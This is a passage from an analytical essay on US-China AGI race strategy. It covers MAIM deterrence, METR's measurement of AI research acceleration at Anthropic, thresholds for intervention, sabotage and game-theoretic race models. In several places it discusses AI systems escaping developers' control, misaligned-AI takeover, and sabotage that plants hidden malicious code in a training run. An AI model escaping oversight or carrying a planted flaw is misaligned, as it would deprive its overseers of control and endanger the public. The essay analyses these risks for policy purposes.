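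Fearon writes that war between great powers before nuclear weapons was like a wrestling match, which the stronger side could win even if it cared less about the outcome. Conflict between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. China would presumably accept more risk to survive than the United States would to conquer it. Fearon therefore thinks that fear of a rival's wonder weapons justifies neither an all-out arms race nor a pre-emptive attack.

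Even if he is right, a war could still start. Karl Mueller, in the same volume, considers preventive attack the most relevant path from an AGI race to war, and argues that leaders will act on what they believe about the technology. They may attack a rival they think is about to gain the power to disarm them, even if no such power is possible.

Fearon's argument also covers only half of the MAIM dilemma. He says he has no considered view on AI systems that act on their own. China's missiles may deter Washington, but they would be no use against an American system that had escaped Washington's control, so China could have reason to fear a careless American project even if it had little to fear from a careful one.

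### Observing progress

A state can try to gauge a rival's AI progress by counting its chips and photographing its data centres. Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that these measures may mislead, because progress also comes from algorithms and model designs that satellites cannot detect. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with R1, a model that had cost much less to develop than the leading American ones.

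Arnold describes two mistakes American spies might make. They might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud-computing service, take it for a bid for superintelligence and recommend sabotage. Or they might miss a new algorithm and do nothing while China pulled ahead. A government that acts on weaker evidence to avoid missing a real breakthrough will also attack more harmless projects. Spying also creates a risk of theft, because an agent who can check on a laboratory's progress can usually steal its methods.

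Hendrycks and Khoja regard poor visibility into rivals' progress as a problem in any race to superintelligence. They hope that spying can provide enough visibility at first and that agreed inspections will supplement it later.

One attempt to measure progress inside a frontier laboratory suggests that judging a rival's progress would be hard. In 2026 METR, a research group that assesses AI risk, had four researchers spend 11 weeks at Anthropic. They saw internal test scores and data on how the company trains its models, and interviewed the people who build them, according to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* Their best estimate was that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year before, but they thought it could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times as fast. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) adds that researchers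 at both organisations were very unsure how to fit the evidence together. A foreign intelligence service would probably have less evidence, and might have to advise its government without knowing whether the rival had sped up by 30% or tripled its pace.

Before the report came out, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers speed up. A rival would need much the same information to judge the danger as to catch up, so a company has commercial reasons to withhold evidence that might reassure a foreign government. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the work.

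METR published its main result on its website, where any rival could read it. The report also revealed that Anthropic had finished training three unreleased models since July. Rodriguez describes them as better than anything the public had then seen, so a foreign analyst who studied only public models would have been months out of date.

Public tests are better at showing how fast AI is improving than how close it is to a particular line. METR measures the length of task a model completes in half of its attempts, based on how long skilled humans take. Its November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), found that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months and had reached up to 27 hours for public models. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that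 the doubling time barely changed under different assumptions. However, a plausible error in the human times could shift the task lengths by a factor of 2.3 either way, turning 27 hours into about 12 or 62. Two governments could therefore agree on the trend but disagree by several months about when a model would reach a given length.

### Agreeing on a threshold

Even with perfect information, a government would not know when to attack, because AI improves a little at a time, whereas a nuclear strike is a single, unmistakable event. Delaney points out that the United States could increase its computing power and the size of its training runs so gradually that no single step would prompt China to intervene, a tactic known as salami slicing. Abecassis adds that developers cannot predict exactly what their next model will be able to do, and that they can improve it considerably after training.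 A model that passes an inspection might therefore be well over the danger line a few months later.

Hendrycks and Khoja think a recursion is a clear enough case, and they deny that deterrence needs an exact line. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response. Nobody knows exactly how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has seemed willing to test the limit. Delaney cites Russian jets and drones near NATO countries. Nobody has announced exactly which intrusions would get one shot down, but Russia would probably be bolder if it knew that none would. If talks failed to make the line clear, an early act of minor sabotage could warn a rival that its project had gone too far.

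These are good arguments against demanding a perfect definition. But a laboratory that automates its research gradually may not know when it has crossed the line, and its staff may disagree about it, whereas pilots know when they have crossed a border and people who shut down a power grid know they have done so.

### Automation by degrees

Evidence from Anthropic suggests that AI research can speed up a great deal before anyone fully automates it. In autumn 2026 human researchers still ran the research and mostly used AI as an assistant, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* That is not an intelligence recursion in the sense used here, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more. Anthropic's benchmark scores had still been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and METR attributed about 80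 per cent of the speed-up to AI.

Staff who used Anthropic's best internal model put their own productivity at about 12 times what it would be without AI. That figure deserves less weight because people find it hard to answer such surveys accurately, as METR (2026) warned in May when reviewing an earlier Anthropic risk report. METR also objected then that Anthropic's argument did not account for the possibility of a large speed-up before full automation.

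Suppose a research project takes people 100 days, and AI can do parts of it almost instantly. If people still have to do 10 days of the work, the project goes ten times faster, and if they have to do only one day of it, a hundred times faster. A laboratory could therefore reach the tenfold pace that Hendrycks and his co-authors imagine for a recursion while people still did a tenth of the work. Removing the last human task would still matter, because research could then continue before anyone understood it. But a rival who feared the speed of research would have had reason to worry long before then.

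Anthropic's safety policy draws a line before full automation, at "dramatic acceleration". According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the policy's definition requires that progress be running, or be about to run, at twice the fastest rate the company sustained before AI contributed much to research, and that AI plausibly be the cause.

Even people who had the definition disagreed about whether Anthropic had crossed this line. In August 2026 the company reported that it did not believe its models had yet produced two years of progress in one year. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the mid-July models carried little risk of catastrophe, but METR considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic then told investors that it "may imminently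 meet" its definition of dramatic acceleration. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the review, read the public version and concluded that Anthropic had already met the definition.

The company had invited METR and shared private data with it. The United States and China would have to settle the same kind of dispute about each other's laboratories with far less goodwill, and one of them might be deciding whether to attack.

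Some sceptics think tests exaggerate how much research AI can take over. Naam uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that models manage much shorter tasks in messy real work than benchmarks suggest. In METR's November tests, models also did worse on tasks that required judgement. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). These findings make it less likely that a full recursion had begun, but they would not make one easier to detect. If judgement is the last part of research that AI takes over, a laboratory might go from partial to full automation with no visible change in its buildings or chips.

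### A military line and a control line

The military danger of a project depends mostly on how far it is ahead of its rivals. Delaney stresses that no level of AI would automatically make the United States supreme, and that China would probably keep its power if its systems were always nearly as good. The danger of losing control depends mostly on how capable a system is compared with the people and tools overseeing it, regardless of whether rivals have similar systems.

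Suppose analysts could score AI systems on a single scale, on which a lead of 30 points would let State A dominate State B and today's methods of control would stop working at a score of 100.

| | A's system | B's system | A's lead | Can A dominate B? | Is A likely to lose control? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long lead | 90 | 50 | 40 | Yes | No |
| Close race | 110 | 105 | 5 | No | Yes |

If A had a long lead, a hawk in B's government would want to sabotage A's project at once, while an alignment researcher would think A could still correct its system. If the race were close, the hawk would see the two sides as roughly equal and find no reason for war, but the researcher would see an emergency that included B's own system.

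A remedy for one danger may do nothing about the other, or make it worse. B could close a long lead by stealing A's model. A commenter on Wildeford and Delaney's article, defending the MAIM paper, suggests that such a theft is arguably sabotage because it narrows the gap. It would bring B up to 90 and end A's dominance, but two governments would then have a system ten points short of the level at which control fails. If A's researchers found better control methods that raised that level from 100 to 120, a close race would become safer, but B would have more to fear if it were far behind, because A could extend its lead without losing control.

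Full automation of AI research is an attractive threshold because it could cross both lines, stretching a short lead into a long one and producing systems that nobody can check. But the threshold would still fail in some cases. A state might build a dangerous lead with research that AI only assists. Or two states might automate their research equally carelessly, and neither could then reasonably threaten the other without stopping its own program.

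In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe propose another way to make AI easier to monitor. They want a cartel of leading states and companies to make military AI recognisably different from civilian AI, for example by using separate hardware. That would help a rival judge the military balance, but it would do much less about loss of control, which could begin in a company's civilian research. Two governments that promise to stop "dangerous" projects may therefore mean different things by the word, if one is worried about the gap between their AI capabilities and the other about how capable AI becomes overall.

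### Stopping the project in time

Abecassis fears that a recursion might move too fast for anyone to identify and respond to. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that, in most projections, a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence. Their argument depends on a moderate speed. If a recursion took two weeks, a rival would have no time to act, and if it took decades, the rival could probably keep up and would have less reason to act.

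Suppose a recursion would take a year and speeds up AI progress tenfold. A rival needs two months to notice it, two to confirm it and one to prepare an attack. In those five months the laboratory makes about four years of progress at the earlier pace, and it may keep copies of the resulting models elsewhere. A security analyst might still consider the attack timely if nobody has yet turned the models into weapons. An alignment researcher would object that several generations of AI had already designed their successors without proper checks, and that the attack would not undo this.

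Hendrycks and Khoja accept that if a recursion proved too close to superintelligence, states could use inspections to enforce earlier lines with wider safety margins. They and Abecassis therefore agree that what matters is how long a recursion would take. But nobody can safely run one to find out, so a government cannot yet use their agreement to decide where to draw the line.

Abecassis also doubts that sabotage would do more than delay a project. Engineers watch a model closely during training and can go back to an earlier saved version if someone tampers with it. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme, probably reached only 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have. In tabletop exercises Abecassis has seen, the United States and China often secretly sabotage each other's AI, and both keep making progress, but more slowly. He admits the sample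 is small.

Delaney counts a six-month delay as success. That might be long enough for China to catch up, which would remove the military danger. For alignment, the value of a delay depends on how people use the time. If both countries spend it repairing data centres and rushing to train replacement models, they will be no better at controlling what they build.

Some kinds of sabotage could make a system harder to control. Delaney suggests that China might insert hidden malicious code into an American training run, or merely claim to have done so, and leave the Americans afraid to use the model for military purposes. This could take away a military advantage without bombing anything. But if the Americans never found the code and used the model anyway, they would have a powerful system with a deliberately planted flaw.

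### Making the threat believable

Wildeford and Delaney's most serious objection is that the United States could deter the sabotage. The first Trump administration declared in its 2018 nuclear posture review that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and a missile attack on a data centre would be even more provocative. China's leaders might accept the risk of American domination in some years rather than risk an immediate nuclear war.

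Retaliation would also be hard to keep limited. Mueller, a co-author of the RAND critique by Rehman and colleagues, compares a state that is losing the race to a chess player who would happily trade a rook for the opponent's queen. If China destroyed America's leading AI project and the United States destroyed China's weaker one in return, China might consider it a good exchange. To deter China, the United States would have to threaten something outside AI, and a dispute about data centres could then become a much wider conflict.

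The standard reply is that a state can show it is serious by escalating gradually. Delaney notes that China has issued many "final warnings" that came to nothing, so Washington might mistake a real one for a bluff, but a series of worsening attacks would be harder to dismiss. Delaney also thinks that American voters care much more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominating the world, and that China would probably accept limits on its own AI as part of a settlement. Still, each attack that makes the threat more believable also brings the two countries closer to the war that security critics fear.

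Mueller expects states to deter large attacks on AI fairly easily, because the harm a major war would do is obvious. Small attacks that nobody can trace are much harder to deter, so governments are most likely to carry out this kind of sabotage. But these attacks also tend to do less damage, which makes them the least likely to stop a determined laboratory.

The United States might also refuse to be deterred. Wildeford and Delaney describe a strategy in which it threatens massive retaliation for any sabotage, strengthens its data centres and hides its AI progress. They call this risky, but are not sure it would be riskier than badly coordinated MAIM. The secrecy would also keep out independent safety researchers.

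Abecassis wants an earlier line, drawn at advanced chips, which would address much of the worry about acting too late but make the threat less believable. A state might risk a war to stop a recursion that could end its independence within the year. It would have more trouble justifying that risk, even to its own generals, over a new data center that might be for ordinary commercial use.

An earlier line would be more believable if states had agreed on it beforehand, because breaking the agreement would be a warning. Without an agreement, moving the line earlier, as alignment critics want, worsens the problem that security critics raise. Mazarr avoids the choice by proposing restraint and resilience instead of threats of preventive war.

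### The uncertain years before AGI

Political scientist Sarah Kreps thinks the most dangerous period is before AGI, when states cannot tell how far their rivals have got. She compares it with the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union knew too little about each other and went through repeated crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. She hopes AGI will eventually help governments avoid such misunderstandings by simulating how a rival would react to sanctions or a blockade, so it might be safer to get through the uncertain period quickly.

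In the next chapter of the same volume, Miles Brundage considers speed the danger. Companies are already cutting corners on safety to beat each other, and the consequences will get worse as they build more capable systems. He also fears that a state which thinks its rival is about to neutralise its nuclear forces will feel it has to strike first. He predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people.

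Kreps assumed that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away and that rivals could roughly judge each other's progress from published test results and computing use. Her argument for speed depends on that openness. So far there has been more of the speed Brundage expected than of the openness Kreps assumed. METR reported a doubling of pace but left out most of the best evidence for it, which would alarm a foreign government while giving it little basis for judging how alarmed to be. Under those conditions, Kreps's concern about uncertainty is a reason to become more open before going any faster.

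Her view also seems to clash with Hendrycks and Khoja's claim that ambiguity can help deterrence, but they want a rival to be unsure exactly what would bring an attack, whereas she worries about states being unsure what a rival can do. If both kinds of uncertainty were present, China might not know whether an American laboratory had begun a recursion, and the laboratory might not know that China was about to act on a guess.

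### What reports of sabotage can show

Public reports are a poor guide to whether states are already sabotaging each other's AI. Engineers who don't detect sabotage will attribute its effects, such as a failed training run, to bad luck or a software bug. A company that finds a saboteur may keep quiet to avoid worrying its investors, and a government may prefer to retaliate in secret. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a sabotage campaign is under way, and a 20 per cent chance that any such campaign would become public within a year. After a year without reports, the observer should lower the first estimate only to about 44 per cent.

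An absence of visible attacks could also mean either that rivals don't care enough to attack, which would count against MAIM, or that laboratories are holding back because they expect an attack, which is what MAIM is supposed to achieve. To tell which, an observer has to check whether any laboratory has openly begun a recursion in the meantime.

A reported attack could be equally hard to interpret. Mueller notes that a war over Taiwan might lead either side to hit the other's AI facilities for ordinary military or economic reasons. A spy who breaks into a laboratory to steal a model may leave much the same traces as one who breaks in to sabotage it. An attack would be evidence for MAIM only if the attacker was responding to the project's progress.

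Threats are more revealing, because a threat cannot deter a rival that has never heard it. Governments can deliver threats in private, though, so the public might miss these as well. If a state admitted to sabotaging a laboratory to stop a recursion, that would confirm only that states are willing to commit such sabotage. Delaney's claim that the other side would back down would remain untested until the victim decided how to respond.

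## How beliefs about catastrophe change the race

Whether a government races, threatens or backs down depends partly on what it expects its rival to do, so researchers usually study these choices with game theory. People who think an AI race is unavoidable often call it a prisoner's dilemma, which Katzke and Futerman dispute. In several later models, whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma depends heavily on how likely it is to end in catastrophe. Security analysts and alignment researchers tend to disagree most about that likelihood.

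### Why racing can look like the only choice

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) begins with a model of the position it opposes, in which two countries each decide whether to race or hold back. If both hold back, each gets a payoff of 3. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. If both race, each gets 2.

If its rival holds back, a country gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If its rival races, the country gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is better in both cases, or "dominates" in game theory terms. Both countries therefore race and get 2 each, though they could have had 3 each if both had held back.

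Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum then change one payoff at a time to reflect their arguments against racing:

| Version | Both hold back | Race alone | Hold back alone | Both race | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 | Race |
| A race is more dangerous | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 | Race |
| Winning is worth less | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 | Race, unless sure the rival won't |
| Cooperation is worth more | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 | Do what the rival does |

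The first change reflects the dangers of a race, which include takeover by misaligned AI, misuse by whoever controls AGI, preventive war, a series of smaller disruptions that ends in collapse, and a gradual transfer of power to AI systems that each follow instructions. Alignment research directly addresses only takeover. A race also makes safety research less useful, because finding out that a system is dangerous helps only if its developer can stop. If racing doubles the speed of progress, researchers also have half as long to work with each generation of AI.

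These are good reasons to cut the payoff from mutual racing from 2 to 1, but racing still dominates, because 1 is more than the 0 a country gets by holding back alone. A country cannot choose its rival's move, so it cannot choose between mutual racing and mutual restraint. It may accept that a race would be terrible for everyone and still think that holding back alone would be worse.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum next cut the lone racer's payoff from 4 to 3, because they doubt that the first AGI would bring a decisive strategic advantage. They say that racing is then no longer dominant, which is true in the strict sense, since a country whose rival holds back does equally well either way. But racing is still better if the rival races, so a government with any doubt that its rival will hold back would still race.

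In their last change, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum raise the payoff from mutual restraint to 5, because they expect cooperation to reduce the risks and bring benefits of its own. Only this change makes holding back the best reply to a rival that holds back. The result is Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt after two hunters who can catch a stag together or a rabbit each alone. A hawk could object that the argument assumes its conclusion, since hawks doubt that the two countries can cooperate so well.

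### Putting a number on catastrophe

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower the payoff from mutual racing to account for its danger, but a country that races alone may also lose control of what it builds. The illustration below, which is not theirs, adds a risk of catastrophe to their starting payoffs. It also treats the sizes of those payoffs as meaningful, whereas Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use only their order.

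Suppose both countries value a catastrophe at −20, and its probability is q if one country races and p if both do. A lone racer then expects a payoff of 4(1 − q) − 20q, and the other country expects −20q. If both race, each expects 2(1 − p) − 20p.

| | q = 1%, p = 2% | q = 5%, p = 10% | q = 10%, p = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Race alone | 3.76 | 2.8 | 1.6 |
| Hold back alone | −0.2 | −1 | −2 |
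| Both race | 1.56 | −0.2 | −2.4 |
| Best choice | Race | Do what the rival does | Hold back |

At the lowest risk, the game is still a prisoner's dilemma. At the middle risk, it is a coordination game like the stag hunt, in which each country wants to hold back if the other does. At the highest risk, a country should hold back even if its rival races, because joining in would add ten percentage points to the chance of catastrophe. If a race between both countries is always twice as risky as a race by one, the game changes when q reaches about 4.2 per cent and again at about 8.3 per cent.

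Small changes in q also greatly change how much trust an agreement needs. At a q of 5 per cent, a country should hold back only if it is at least 80 per cent sure that its rival will too. At a q of 8 per cent, it needs to be only 8 per cent sure. Convincing evidence that AI is slightly more dangerous could therefore help an agreement as much as extensive inspection would.

Two governments can accept this model and still disagree about what to do. Suppose the first believes the figures in the left-hand column and the second believes those in the middle column. The first will race whatever its rival does. The second would prefer a mutual halt, but it knows the first will race, so it races too. The first values this outcome at 1.56 and the second at −0.2. They disagree because they hold different values of q. Governments that agree on q could still disagree about how bad a catastrophe would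 be. If the first government valued a catastrophe at −100 instead of −20, racing alone would be worth only 2.96 to it even at a 1 per cent risk, and it would hold back if it trusted its rival to do the same.

The game changes if a close race is far more dangerous than a lone one. With a q of 1 per cent and a p of 15 per cent, a lone racer still gets 3.76, but a mutual race yields −1.3, which is worse than the −0.2 from holding back alone. This is the game of chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other, each hoping the other will swerve. Aschenbrenner's case for a long American lead has roughly this form, because he thinks that a leader with time to spare can be careful and that a close race would be reckless. China would then do better to hold back. But the same payoffs give China a reason to convince the United States that it will never stop, and if both countries commit to racing,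 they get the worst result.

### Fear of defeat and the need for trust

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 forum post by a philosophy teacher, separates the effects of the two worries more clearly. It sets the payoff at zero if nobody builds superintelligence. If somebody does, the builder either wins or loses control, and losing control ruins everyone. The game stops being a prisoner's dilemma once the chance of losing control exceeds a threshold. If losing control is nine times as bad as winning is good, for example, that threshold is 10 per cent.

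The crossover does not depend on how bad it would be to lose to a rival, even though fear of losing is the usual reason for racing. A country deciding whether to break a mutual halt compares the halt with racing alone, and it cannot lose to a rival that is not racing.

The more a country fears losing, the more it must trust its rival before agreeing to halt. Suppose doom is nine times as bad as winning is good and has a 20 per cent chance of happening. If losing to the rival is as bad as winning is good, a country should hold back when it is at least 44 per cent sure that its rival will too. If losing is five times as bad, it should require about 71 per cent. In this model, a government needs both the alignment researcher's estimate of the risk of doom, which determines whether a halt can be stable at all, and the security analyst's fear of losing, which determines how good the inspections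 must be.

A commenter on the post points out that leaders might value winning very highly because superintelligence could save them from dying of old age. That would raise the crossover point, the probability of doom above which they would prefer a halt. A leader who thought doom was only as bad as winning was good would need to put the chance of doom above 50 per cent before preferring a halt.

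### RAND's model

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, built a similar model at RAND to give both sides of the policy debate a common framework. Two countries each choose to develop AGI at a baseline pace or at an accelerated pace that gives less attention to reducing risk. One country is certain to get AGI first, and it receives a payoff of A while the other receives B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country has a chance x of being first, where x is less than half. If either accelerates, both lose c, which stands for the risk of catastrophe.

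The first country's expected payoffs are:

| | Rival: baseline | Rival: accelerated |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.5A + 0.5B | xA + (1 − x)B − c |
| Accelerated | (1 − x)A + xB − c | 0.5A + 0.5B − c |

If the rival stays at the baseline, accelerating raises a country's chance of being first from 0.5 to 1 − x, an increase of 0.5 − x. Being first instead of second is worth A − B. A country therefore gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) by accelerating and pays c. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if

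(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

and a coordination game if the left side is smaller than c.

For example, let A be 10, B be 2 and x be 0.2. Accelerating then brings an expected gain of 0.3 × 8, or 2.4. If c is 1, a country should accelerate. If c is 3, it should stay at the baseline as long as its rival does.

If the rival accelerates, a country faces the same loss c whether or not it accelerates too. The loss therefore doesn't affect its choice, and it should accelerate however large c is. For this reason, Abraham and colleagues put great weight on ways for countries to verify each other's pace. The right-hand column of the earlier illustration gives a different answer because it assumes that a second racer adds to the danger. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that such an assumption would change their game.

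The cost c also combines the dangers of uncontrolled AGI, misuse by people who want to make weapons, and instability that leads to war between great powers. A general who fears war and an alignment researcher who fears misaligned AI could agree that c is large and that both countries should slow down. They might still disagree about a treaty that reduced only one of those two dangers.

### Repeated choices, weapons and sabotage

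Countries can change their pace over time, so Abraham and colleagues also model a race over many rounds. In each round AGI may arrive and end the game. If it doesn't, the countries earn interim returns from ordinary AI progress.

Suppose each country picks one pace and keeps to it, with the same values as before and c equal to 1. A country that accelerates alone can expect to gain 1.4 when AGI arrives. If there is a 10 per cent chance of AGI in each round, mutual restraint is stable as long as it gives each country at least 0.16 more per round than accelerating alone. At a 50 per cent chance, the difference has to be at least 1.4. Restraint is thus easiest to maintain while AGI is distant and hardest just before it arrives, when alignment researchers would want it most.

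Countries that respond to each other's past behaviour can also each stay at the baseline until the other accelerates, and then accelerate permanently. This threat can keep both at the baseline if AGI is likely to take many rounds and if, in the meantime, both benefit more from slow progress than from fast progress. The second condition is doubtful for companies that earn more by releasing better models sooner. Each country must also be able to tell when the other has accelerated, which would be hard from outside a laboratory.

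Root, also at RAND, is more pessimistic about repetition. He starts with a single round between the United States and China, in which mutual cooperation would bring the most economic growth but both countries sabotage each other. He then adds "wonder weapons" (which follow from an AGI breakthrough), repeated play, and pre-emptive strikes, each of which makes the competition less stable. In Abraham and colleagues' notation, a wonder weapon would widen the gap between A and B. If the gap in the example grew from 8 to 20, c would have to exceed 6 instead of 2.4 before the countries had any reason to hold back together.

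Repeating a game normally helps players cooperate because each can punish the other later. A disarming strike or a decisive weapon removes the later rounds, so the threat of punishment no longer deters defection.

Hendrycks and colleagues also expect mutual sabotage by default, but they think governments can turn it into a stable standoff based on threats. In Root's game, the countries sabotage each other and both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. When Root adds risks that build up over time, such as misuse, misalignment and the spread of dangerous systems, both countries could eventually have a reason to cooperate on nonproliferation. Like Abraham and colleagues, he gets cooperation only by making the shared danger large enough.

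### When the race has already begun

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that increasing the danger will not help once a race is under way. He says that Abraham and colleagues describe countries that can still decide whether to start, while he models countries that are already racing and must choose when to deploy AGI.

Investors facing an uncertain, irreversible decision normally have a reason to wait, because they may learn something that saves them from a costly mistake. Tan argues that waiting to deploy AGI does not protect a country from its rival's mistake. If the rival deploys a misaligned system, both countries suffer the catastrophe, and if it deploys a safe one, the country that waited loses its independence. Because the catastrophe would be equally bad for leader and follower, it cancels out when a country compares deploying first with coming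 second.

Tan calls the result a "suicide region", a range of conditions in which countries rationally deploy AGI even though they expect it to do them more harm than good. A worse potential catastrophe enlarges the region, because countries still deploy but expect net harm in more cases. The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* applies the argument to Washington and Beijing, which may both understand that the technology is unsafe but be more afraid of the other getting it first.

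Tan is closer to Abraham and colleagues than he seems, because in their model, too, the harm from a catastrophe cancels out if the rival accelerates. They differ on whether a country can still expect its rival to hold back. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argued in mid-2025 that no race to AGI had started, because governments were investing little in frontier AI, researchers still moved between countries, and anyone could download many of the leading models. The evidence is more mixed now, since Chinese companies still publish strong models but the American president speaks of a winner and a loser.

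Even in a race, the cancellation assumes that a country's own racing does not add to the danger. In the earlier illustration, suppose the rival races and creates a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe. If a second racer leaves the risk at 10 per cent, racing is worth −0.2 and holding back is worth −2, so the country should race. If a second racer raises the risk to 20 per cent, racing is worth −2.4, so the country should hold back. A second racer probably does add some risk, because two systems might escape instead of one, and a leader with a close pursuer has more reason to skip tests. Determining whether it adds enough to matter requires empirical evidence that none of these models provides.

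Tan also predicts that smaller disasters will not slow the race, because they do not reduce the reward for winning. The 2026 attack on Hugging Face is an early test. It prompted calls to slow down, including from Amodei, which is more than one would expect from Tan's theory, but calling for a slowdown is much easier than giving up a lead.

Tan suggests two remedies. One is to make whoever deploys an unsafe AGI liable for the damage to both players. A company might fear this, but no court could enforce it against the United States or China, and nobody could enforce it after human extinction. The other is to share the winner's gains, so that coming second is less frightening. Aschenbrenner and Amodei have both proposed versions of this for their own reasons, although in their plans the leader makes the offer from a position of strength.

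### A leader and a follower

Most of these models treat the two countries as identical, but the United States and China have different amounts of computing power and are pursuing somewhat different kinds of AI. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) gives one country a head start. In its model, a country that races is more likely to win, but if it wins, there is a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe, a figure based loosely on surveys of AI researchers. A country that pauses runs no such risk but is slower.

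Depending on the values, both countries pause, both race, each wants to pause if the other will, or only the leader pauses. Roussel and colleagues call the last case "Subversion". It occurs because the leader is likely to win anyway and gains little by racing, while the follower can win only by cutting corners.

In an example worked out from their formulas, the winner takes everything, and the leader has a 90 per cent chance of winning if both countries are equally careful. If the leader pauses and the follower races, the follower's chance rises from 10 to about 33 per cent. If a catastrophe is twice as bad as winning is good, the leader should pause whatever the follower does, and the follower should race. If a catastrophe is five times as bad, the follower should pause too.

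In this example, whether there is a race depends on the follower's view of catastrophe. An American campaign to convince Washington that AI is dangerous would achieve little, because the United States, as the leader, already has enough reason to pause. Convincing Beijing would be much more useful. Someone who thinks the two countries are nearly level would need to convince both.

Roussel and colleagues present their result as support for a moratorium on superintelligence, but in their equations, when both countries "pause", the race continues and one of them still wins, with no chance of catastrophe. This kind of pause is closer to slow and careful development than to a ban. The model also assumes that enough care makes superintelligence safe, which Yudkowsky denies. Supporters of careful development and supporters of prohibition could therefore both cite the paper while wanting different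 treaties.

The paper argues that governments are coming to see loss of control as a worse outcome than they once did, and cites open letters, opinion polls, summits and new safety institutes. These show growing concern, but they are weak evidence about how a president would weigh catastrophe against losing the race. People can tell a pollster that AI threatens humanity without saying how much national power they would give up to reduce the threat.

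Roussel and colleagues note that adding more players generally makes restraint harder. In the earlier illustration, a country at a 5 per cent risk needed to be 80 per cent sure that its rival would hold back. Being 90 per cent sure of one rival is therefore enough. But a country that is 90 per cent sure of each of five independent rivals can be only 59 per cent sure that all of them will hold back. Companies also compete within countries, and American presidents have elections to consider, so the United States may not act as a single player with a single set of payoffs.

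Abraham and colleagues list other complications. A follower might gain by copying the leader's work cheaply, and a fast developer might lose its lead after causing a minor accident that turns the public against AI. The United States may care more about building frontier models while China cares more about putting them to use, so each could think it was winning. How much the winner would gain is also uncertain. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* concludes that the effects of AGI and superintelligence on international relations are very hard to predict.

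### How much risk would a government accept?

During the Manhattan Project, Arthur Compton set a limit of three in a million on the acceptable risk that an atomic explosion would destroy the Earth. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that officials in an AI race may tolerate a risk of catastrophe of 10 per cent or more. The models help explain how responsible people could accept such different risks.

One explanation is that they value human survival differently. In the starting game, a country that expects its rival to hold back gains 1 by racing alone. If it values a catastrophe at −6, it should accept a risk of up to 10 per cent for that gain. For its limit to match Compton's, it would have to value a catastrophe at about −333,000. An official who tolerates a 10 per cent risk just to get ahead implicitly treats catastrophe as a very small loss, and might be uncomfortable saying so in public.

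The official may instead have a different belief about the rival. Suppose he values a catastrophe at −20 and is certain that the rival will race, which creates a 5 per cent risk of catastrophe. If his own country races too, the risk rises to 10 per cent. He therefore values racing at −0.2 and holding back at −1, so he accepts the 10 per cent risk. He would have rejected the same risk if he had trusted the rival. Evidence that the rival was willing to stop might change his mind, but arguments about the value of humanity would not.

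*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* reports that Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10 per cent or more, and that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind have said it is not zero. The paper concludes that, by their own estimates, cooperation with China should be possible. That follows if they also think a catastrophe would be many times worse than winning would be good. Some of them may agree and still build systems they consider so dangerous because they doubt that anyone else will stop.

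Physicists could calculate the risk of igniting the atmosphere before they tested the atomic bomb, but nobody can yet calculate the chance of losing control of a superintelligence. An official who adopted Compton's limit could not show that a project met it, and so in practice would have to forbid the project. An official who demanded proof that the risk was above 10 per cent before stopping a project could not get that proof either, and so would allow it. Until the estimates improve, who bears the burden of proof may matter more than where the limit is set.

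### What people do in exercises

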